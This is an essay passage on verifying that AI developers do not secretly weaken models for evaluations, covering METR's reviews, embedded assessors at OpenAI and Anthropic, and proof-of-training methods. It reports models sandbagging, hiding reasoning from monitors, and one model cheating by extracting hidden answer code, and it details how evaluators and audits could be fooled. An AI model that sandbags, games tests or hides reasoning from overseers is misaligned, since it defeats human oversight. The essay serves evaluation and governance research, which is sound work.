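METR listed ten assumptions and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a short explanation. The first, which comes close to the promise, is that the model "did not undergo any training or modification aimed at silently reducing" a capability related to certain thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The wording is broader than the promise in one way, because it also rules out training that would "predictably" cause a silent reduction. A company could not honestly confirm the assumption if it used a shallow method to remove dangerous knowledge and should have expected that method to mask the knowledge instead. The wording still does not rule out accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

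In another way the wording is much narrower, because it covers only the thresholds for autonomy and for AI research and development. WordMill, the imaginary company that hid its model's talent for political persuasion, could truthfully have confirmed the statement, and so could a company that had hidden its model's knowledge of pathogens. This scope made sense for a review of sabotage, but an evaluator worried about other abilities would need to name them.

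The word "silently" keeps the question from penalising useful safety work. In the same review, METR suggested that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming strategies from its training data. If the checklist ruled out every reduction, a developer that followed similar advice on an ability the checklist covers could not confirm the first assumption. Under the current wording, the developer can still confirm the assumption if it discloses the reduction. But METR did not specify whom the developer has to tell. If Anthropic disclosed a reduction only to METR, it would not be silent towards METR, even though the public would not know about it.

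Several other assumptions close off ways of getting a low score without lowering the ability itself:

| Assumption | What a developer might otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Nobody had seen the model sandbag at any point in training, and monitoring that should have caught it was running | Keep quiet about early signs that the model was underperforming by itself |
| METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | Give METR a weaker set-up and let it report the result |
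| The model had no known abilities that required tools, settings or methods METR lacked | Keep secret the way to unlock an ability |
| The company knew of no reason for the model's written reasoning to look misleadingly innocent | Train the model to leave suspicious thoughts out |
| METR had all the information that researchers would consider essential for judging the most the model could do | Withhold its most impressive internal results |

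Many of these assumptions concern only what the company knows, and a company can know little because it hasn't looked. METR dealt with this in the sandbagging item by asking Anthropic to confirm that it had run suitable monitoring.

Anthropic had argued in its report that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people give capable models more work and so more chances to do harm. It added that it had trained Opus 4 hard for reliable performance, which would have made sandbagging difficult. METR disagreed with the first point, because a model might prefer to mislead researchers about its progress and wait for a better opportunity. It also noted that training for reliability on short tasks might leave a model free to sandbag on long ones. A developer could use the same gap between short and long tasks to make a model underperform selectively.

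### Answers that only METR saw

METR could not disclose Anthropic's answers or which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed, so the public doesn't know whether Anthropic confirmed that it had made no silent reductions. METR presumably saw nothing alarming, since it agreed with the company's overall conclusion.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because explaining how a company trains its models could help competitors. Answering yes or no to whether the first assumption holds would reveal much less. Publishing the answer would also make a false one riskier, because former employees who knew it was false could see it and object.

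OpenAI accepted more exposure a few weeks later. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of the company's assurances, including that "relevant capabilities were not artificially suppressed in the model." METR added that it had not independently verified the assurances and had assumed they were true. Anyone at OpenAI who knew this one was false could at least have read it and said so. The summary also leaves out "silently", so taken literally it would rule out even removing capabilities openly.

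### Employees as a check

METR tried two ways of using Anthropic's staff to check the answers. It asked the company to make the completed checklist available to employees. The review does not record whether Anthropic did so. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to look for misrepresentations.

If everyone can read the answers, someone with unusual knowledge, such as an engineer who worked on one odd training run, may notice a false one. Interviewing people who haven't read the answers produces accounts that the official version hasn't influenced. An evaluator that wants both benefits would do better to hold the interviews before circulating the answers.

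Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could also privately contact other employees. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between that person's account and the company's answers.

One interview provides very little evidence. Suppose 200 people at a company know enough about a model's training to be worth interviewing, and 10 of them know that the company lowered the model's scores. Interviewing one person at random gives a 5% chance of reaching one of the ten, and interviewing twenty gives about a 66% chance. If each of the ten would admit the truth only half the time, twenty interviews would expose the deception about 40% of the time.

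Volunteers are also not a random sample. People who took part in a deception are unlikely to volunteer unless they want to confess, and even then they might hesitate to answer a call that their managers can see. METR's freedom to approach others privately is therefore more useful than the open call.

Such interviews might have helped at Volkswagen, where supervisors overruled engineers who objected. In a confidential interview, the engineers could have told an outsider, though they would still have needed protection from losing their jobs.

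METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of failures to follow its scaling policy on sabotage. This reply has the same weakness as the rest of the checklist, because METR had to rely on Anthropic's account of what complaints it had received.

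### The answer that changed

One of Anthropic's answers, about the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), was probably wrong. If training punishes a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing that reasoning down without behaving any better. Evaluators look in the chain of thought for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, so this kind of training can hide it.

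Anthropic first told METR that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its risk report and later described the problem publicly when it released another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

This looks like an honest mistake. Training a large model involves many people, and whoever fills in a questionnaire has to collect the facts from them. A company trying to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer, which METR could not have disproved. The episode is therefore some evidence of Anthropic's honesty, but it is also a reason not to rely on a company's first answer, even when that answer is honest.

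If outsiders had treated Anthropic's original false answer as a broken promise, they would have punished the company for investigating, and the next company to find such an error would have had a reason to keep quiet. But if they excused every corrected answer, a dishonest company could lie and then offer a correction whenever someone came close to the truth. A sensible compromise would be to excuse a false answer if the company corrects it before outsiders have independent evidence against the company.

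Later reviews found more mistakes. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. In another review, published in May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer.

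Honest errors should sometimes make a model look safer and sometimes more dangerous, so errors that always made it look safer would suggest a motive. Anthropic's original answer about training pressure made its models look easier to monitor than they were, and the miscounted survey answer presumably made Opus 4.6 look slightly less capable. The flawed test made the model look more dangerous. Three errors are too few to reveal a pattern, but evaluators could usefully count the errors in each direction.

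Repeating an error could also make it harder to excuse as an honest mistake. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi puts one part of the company's August 2026 report under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". If that was the same problem again, Anthropic had known about it for almost a year.

METR can make lying somewhat harder by asking for facts that have to fit together, because a dishonest company would then need several consistent lies instead of one. The obstacle is greater if different employees hold the real numbers. METR asked Anthropic how much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, had gone into successive models. It also learned whether Opus 4's final score on a programming test matched the trend from early in its training. If a company had secretly cut an ability late in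 training, the final score might fall below that trend. But Anthropic supplied both sets of figures, and METR could not directly verify the compute estimates.

When METR published the 2025 review, it acknowledged that it had relied on Anthropic to answer many questions in good faith. It said its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

### A measurement between 11 and 270 hours

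METR's own tests have meanwhile become less able to replace a developer's assurances. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. The model's time horizon, one of METR's main measures, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts:

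| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success can overstate it. With this much uncertainty, a developer could have trained away half of the model's ability without the result looking unusual. If a safety rule had applied at 40 hours or more, whether the model crossed that threshold would have depended entirely on the scoring method. However, METR already had a standard method, so nobody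 could pick the most convenient one after seeing the results.

METR judged how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was using the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models. That may well be right, but the conclusion depends partly on evidence from the developer.

The same thing happened with Anthropic's models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, drew on a little additional evidence from Anthropic, and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Three months later, for Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and METR added a few tests of its own.

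If evaluators can't find the limit of a model's ability themselves, a dishonest developer can leave out its best internal results, which is easier than training the model to underperform. The promise as worded would not cover that omission, so evaluators should ask for assurance both that nobody has silently weakened the model and that the developer has shared the strongest evidence of what it can do.

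### Who controls the text

Outsiders can learn what METR found only if METR is free to tell them. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But it warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

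A company's right to block a review matters even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell whether a review has been blocked. Investors have the same problem when they see a bond's one favourable rating and don't know whether the issuer hid another. METR might also soften a draft in advance to avoid a dispute, though it has published criticism of Anthropic. In its May 2026 review, METR found Anthropic's evidence about automated research inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere.

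The terms varied from one review to the next:

| Published | Subject | The developer's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's first sabotage report | Review before publication |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approval |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Review and editing, with METR signing off the final text |
| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Veto and redaction |
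| November 5, 2026 | Automated research section of the same report | Redaction of non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had happened |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Review and editing, with METR signing off the final text |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions during its review. They expected different terms in future.

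The terms were better for the November 5 review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, a finding that a developer might want to suppress.

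The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 was published four days later under the older terms, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its independence. METR made those observations in September, before Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's and gave up any veto over the team's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

Even under better terms, these evaluations are not audits of the promise. METR (2026) states that in its work on Claude Opus 5.5, it did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies.

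METR avoids one weakness of credit rating agencies. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR has other backers, and its *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it still depends on developers for access, so a company that disliked a review could offer less next time.

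### Rerunning parts of the training

An evaluator would depend less on a developer's answers if it could check the training itself. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They called it proof of training data, and it works roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer keeps the data in the order it used them, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
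2. The developer commits to this record by handing over a hash, a short code calculated from the record. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but any later change to the record would produce a different hash.
3. The verifier picks some stretches of training between one checkpoint and the next. It loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training with the recorded data and code, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

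If the developer secretly used other data in one of those stretches, the rerun should produce different weights. The developer must make its commitment before it learns which stretches the verifier will choose, or it could clean up only those.

Choi and colleagues built on an earlier method called proof of learning, which others had found ways to fool. They added a procedure for fixing the random choices in training in advance, so that a developer can't search for a set that suits it. They also used the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen, which lets a verifier test with little computation whether the model recently trained on the listed data. Finding unlisted data this way is harder because the verifier would first have to guess what they were. In their experiments, the combined checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on proof of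 learning.

The chance of catching a developer that cheats depends on how much of the training run it altered. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, the developer altered 10 of them, and the verifier reruns 100 at random. Each altered segment has a 90% chance of escaping, so the chance that all ten escape is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If a rerun always exposes an alteration, the verifier has about a 65% chance of catching at least one. In the earlier example of the honesty condition, a 65% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating for gains 13 times as large as a 5% chance could.

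To have a 95% chance of catching the tampering, the verifier would have to rerun about 260 segments. If the developer needed to alter only one segment, 100 reruns would catch it 10% of the time, and the verifier would need 950 reruns for a 95% chance. Random sampling therefore works well against widespread tampering but can easily miss a small, well-placed change.

A developer may need only a few days of dishonest training at the end of an honest run to make a model underperform on evaluations. The verifier should therefore rerun all of the final stages and a sample of the rest. The final stages often include reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. This is hard to repeat because the attempts involve chance and sometimes outside software.

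Reruns don't always expose an alteration, either. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, because the chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. These differences grow over many steps. A verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a developer could try to hide a small alteration within that tolerance. If a rerun exposed an altered segment only half the time, the 65% would fall to about 40%.

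Later work has taken two approaches to this problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh had the developer calculate more precisely than necessary, round the results and record how it had rounded the ambiguous ones. An auditor with different chips could then reproduce the training exactly. They showed this for models of up to 117 million weights, far smaller than today's leading models.

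*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), describes a way to verify training without rerunning it. The developer produces a cryptographic proof that it trained the model correctly on the data it committed to, and the verifier can check the proof in a fraction of a second without seeing the data. Producing the proof took about 15 minutes per training step for a network of 10 million weights, so the method is far too slow for a large model.

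Reruns are more practical but still expensive. Repeating a tenth of a training run takes about a tenth of the computing power, and it requires suitable chips and access to the developer's data and weights. A company would probably insist that the verifier work on its premises, and the verifier would then need some assurance that the company's machines were doing what they appeared to do.

### What a developer can hide behind an authentic record

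A successful rerun shows that the recorded data and code produced the recorded weights, but it doesn't rule out data chosen to make the model underperform. A developer could include examples that teach the model to fail hacking tests, and could record every one of them accurately. The verifier would still have to find those examples among billions of documents and recognise what they were for.

Even a careful reader of the training data might miss signs that a developer trained a model to underperform. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, built from the same starting point and trained on those lists, developed the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. A developer might be able to pass on a tendency to underperform in a similar way, using data that look meaningless.

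A verifier also can't learn much from the record about what the developer left out. If the training data contain almost nothing about cyberattacks, the developer may have filtered that material out or never collected it. To detect an undisclosed removal, the verifier would need to compare the filtering records with the developer's public statements. If the recorded run began with an existing model, the verifier would also need that model's training record.

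A developer could also keep a perfect record of one model and give evaluators another. After the recorded training ended, it could briefly train a copy to do badly and submit that copy for testing. Comparing hashes of the tested weights and the final checkpoint would expose the switch, but only if the evaluator had access to the weights it was testing. METR usually tests models through an API, a connection to the developer's servers, so it can't see which weights produce the answers.

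A developer could lower a model's score without changing its weights, for example by adding a hidden instruction to every request from an evaluator's account or by giving that account less computing time per question. To rule this out, someone has to check, on the company's own servers, that evaluators, customers and staff all get the same model, run in the same way.

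## Outside assessors placed inside AI companies

An embedded assessor could make that check. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to some of its records, models and staff. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued against relying on these pre-release tests in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

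Embedding also makes the promise easier to check, because it lets outsiders see some of the training. Suppose a model solved 30%, 45% and 58% of a set of hacking tasks at three points in its training, then only 38% at the end. An assessor who could test the earlier checkpoints would see the drop and ask what had caused it, while an evaluator with only the finished model would just record 38%.

### From September's pledges to December's deadlines

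AI companies began to promise this kind of access after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge on September 12. Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

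That month both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much weaker than Altman's promise, because a company could satisfy it by hiring a firm to run one narrow test.

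On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. It said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

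The accord's commitments had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines. Stan reports that by December 31 each signatory must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and a company could meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract, since there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

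### What OpenAI's assessors will examine

OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks:

| Assessor | Subject | Does OpenAI pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Unclear |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably later its monitoring | No, under METR's general policy |
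| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | No, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help OpenAI monitor and debug training | Unclear |

Apollo's pilot is the most relevant to the promise, because it examines training, testing and internal use together. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. Apollo will assess four claims:

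- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo had published nearly the same list on October 1 in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which presented the items as claims a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. A day earlier, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This makes an unfavourable finding harder to dismiss, because the company has agreed in advance on what it is claiming.

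For the training part of the assessment, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, evaluation results and records of changes it made during training. Apollo can also examine OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and talk to researchers who can explain the records. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will describe the questions Apollo could not assess.

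#### The missing fifth claim

None of the four claims covers a developer that deliberately makes its own model underperform. Apollo Research uses "subversion" to mean that a model works against its developer. The imaginary Mill-2, which hid its ability to copy itself, would probably count as subversive. Mill-1 would not, because it failed the persuasion test as WordMill had trained it to.

A model like Mill-1 could therefore satisfy every claim. Its training would have rewarded it for doing what the company wanted, it might never rebel in tests or in internal use, and it would have no subversive reasoning to detect.

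Apollo's team might still find the deception, since evidence of it would be in the training records the team will examine. But OpenAI chooses which checkpoints are "selected" and presumably has a large say in which data are "relevant". A developer that had secretly trained a model to fail hacking tests would have strong reason to classify the training examples it used as unrelated to subversion.

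METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities for examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample checkpoints, monitoring records, and the model's recorded attempts at tasks. This could expose underperformance that developed during the run. But a developer could add underperformance afterwards in a short, separate training stage, which METR's first assessment would not cover.

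The obvious remedy is a fifth claim, that nobody trained or altered the model to silently lower its evaluation results. METR's checklist already contains similar wording. To assess the claim, Apollo would need a complete list of checkpoints, the records of the last stages of training, and the best scores OpenAI's own staff obtained. Apollo already has access to some records of each kind, so the extra work might be modest. If OpenAI has kept the promise, OpenAI itself has good reason to ask for the fifth claim.

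### What assessors may say in public

An assessor that discovers a broken promise must also be able to tell outsiders. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Conversations with staff have stricter rules. Apollo can't publish information based on them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

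The rule has a reasonable purpose. An engineer may misremember something or know only part of the story, and even Anthropic's considered answer to METR about its training was probably wrong. An attestation also makes the company responsible for a statement that would otherwise be an informal remark.

But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI lowered a model's hacking score. If this were true, OpenAI would be very unlikely to confirm it. Unless Apollo found independent proof, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

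A refusal is stronger evidence of a broken promise when honest companies rarely refuse. Suppose outsiders think there is a 2% chance that a developer has broken the promise, and assume that any developer that broke it would refuse. If an honest developer would refuse 10% of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises that probability to about 17%, but if an honest developer would refuse half the time, it rises only to about 4%. Companies should therefore keep refusals rare, and Apollo should say as precisely as it can what it asked OpenAI to confirm.

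The engineer's remark would still be useful as a tip. An assessor that reran random parts of the training could easily miss a single altered segment, but if it knew which week to examine, it might need to rerun only a few segments.

However, staff may be reluctant to give such tips. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company would therefore find out if such an employee contacted the team to expose a false score. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety, which may make others more cautious, whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

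The list of approved employees matters even if nobody volunteers. Enough interviews with randomly chosen staff would probably reach someone who knew about a lowered score, but a company that chooses the interviewees can leave out everyone who knew. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo could test this by requesting interviews with employees it picked at random and publishing how many requests OpenAI refused.

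#### Internal models

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week pilot in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and some of OpenAI's unpublished tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

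But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a developer could use such a model to exceed a shared limit like the one Pachocki has proposed. Transluce might notice that the model was more capable than its official scores implied, but the other parties to the agreement wouldn't learn this from Transluce's report.

The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This guards against executives who mislead their own board, but it gives a rival or a foreign government little reason for trust. A better rule might let the assessor publish a yes-or-no answer on whether the internal model's reported scores were accurate, without describing the model.

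### What eleven weeks inside Anthropic produced

METR's work at Anthropic is further along and gives some idea of what access can achieve. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

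They asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The finding led to calls for new regulation, so an embedded assessor can evidently publish conclusions that cause trouble for its host.

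Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

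Because of these redactions, outsiders have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Someone who trusts METR's competence and honesty learns something important, but a rival government that doesn't trust METR learns much less, because it can't examine the evidence and reach its own conclusion.

Access didn't settle every question for METR either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

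When METR used only Anthropic's models, it found that scores on a broad index of abilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Neither explanation implies that anyone lowered a score on purpose. But if honest scores can vary this much for reasons that are hard to identify from inside the company, a small deliberate reduction could easily go unnoticed.

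Fifteen interviews are a considerable improvement on the single one METR managed for its 2025 review. In the earlier example, where ten of 200 employees knew, interviewing fifteen at random would have about a 55% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. But METR was asking about the pace of research, so an employee who knew about a lowered score might not have mentioned it.

#### A claim that an assessor can check

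In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing verification and auditing too early. AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced model might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may simply have learned during training to game the test.

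Cotra's objection applies strongly to Apollo's claims. To confirm that strong evaluations do not produce subversion, Apollo must decide which evaluations are strong enough, and experts could reasonably disagree about which ones are.

The promise is easier to audit in this respect because it is mainly a claim about what people at the company did. If someone trained the model to silently lower its score, they probably left traces in code, data, messages or people's memories. An assessor might never find those traces, but would know what to look for. So it would be odd for embedded assessments to attempt the harder scientific questions and leave this one out.

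### How well the pilots could withstand deception

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for comparing such arrangements in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). The scale's four AI Assurance Levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

None of the pilots is close to the top of this scale, and OpenAI's appear to belong at or near the bottom. Those with a published length last weeks or months, each covers only part of OpenAI's work, and all rely on the company for access to records. METR's arrangement at Anthropic may rank higher if the employee-like access is broad and lasting, but METR's published work so far has depended largely on data that Anthropic supplied.

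Assessors' continuous presence is important because tampering may be brief. Suppose a developer needs three consecutive days during the year to train a model to underperform. A six-week visit at a random time would overlap with those days about 12% of the time, and a four-month visit about 34%. The developer also knows when the assessors are coming and can choose other days. Assessors can examine old records, but they must then verify that the records are complete and unaltered.

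To guard against deception, an assessor would also have to choose which records to see, speak privately to any employee, and confirm that the model it tests is the one that came out of training. Hashes and partial reruns could help check the records. Such an audit would be far more intrusive than anything OpenAI has agreed to. Companies would have a legitimate reason to hesitate, because it would also give outsiders more chances to steal valuable secrets.

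The pilots can still be useful despite their low place on the scale, because an audit that assumes good faith can catch honest mistakes. Such mistakes seem to be common, judging by METR's reviews of Anthropic. But a clean result is not evidence that a company hasn't deceived anyone.

### The case for starting small

Even so, the pilots could make cheating less attractive. If embedded assessors raised the yearly chance of detection from 5% to 10%, the honesty condition implies that a developer would have to gain twice as much from cheating for it to be worthwhile.

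Assessors also make deception take more work. Without them, the few people who lowered a score would only have to keep quiet. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, never had an outsider in the building asking to see the software. With outsiders reading training records and asking questions, the people who lowered the score might have to keep false records and persuade colleagues to support them, and each extra participant is another possible witness.

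The pilots also build practical knowledge that stricter oversight would need. Assessors learn how a company stores its records and which requests it refuses, and the company learns how to admit outsiders without leaking secrets. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

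Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily choosing credible partners and useful investigations. He thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's September pledge.

### What the critics object to

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

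Slack access would be particularly useful for checking the promise. Assessors could search for the name of a dangerous-capability test and read what staff wrote in the days before the model took it. Messages written at the time are harder to fake than answers prepared for an assessor. Staff who were careful to hide sabotage would avoid writing anything incriminating, but colleagues who noticed an odd drop in a score might ask about it on Slack.

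OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurances for its most advanced models, replied that assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both descriptions could be accurate, since access can be deep but narrow. Breadth probably matters more for catching deception, because a dishonest company can keep incriminating material outside the area it opens to assessors.

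Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed safety employees, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the September tweet had been "just an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. He may have a grievance over his dismissal, but he also knows more than most critics about how OpenAI works with evaluators.

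The pilots could also reassure people too much, as reputation seemed to do in the laboratory experiments. If a government tested OpenAI's models less thoroughly because assessors were inside the company, the overall chance of detecting a false score could fall. A drop from 5% to 4% would lower the limit in the honesty condition by a fifth. Governments should therefore keep up their own testing until they know what the assessors checked.

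#### Money and other ties

Some assessors have removed the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from the companies they assess. METR took none from Anthropic for its eleven weeks there, and Transluce and its staff are accepting none from OpenAI.

It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research or Goodfire, or whether Anthropic pays SecureBio or Accenture. A fee would not necessarily corrupt the assessors, and Accenture in particular has many other clients it could lose if its findings were biased. But outsiders need to know who pays, how much, and whether the company can withhold the money after an unfavourable finding. Each assessor could publish this without revealing anything about the models.

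Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the possibility of a later offer could influence Goodfire's owners far more than any fee. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Governments should probably not count it as an audit.

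Anthropic has stated that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve, because even an unpaid evaluator depends on developers for access. Losing that access could hurt an evaluator as much as losing a paying client.

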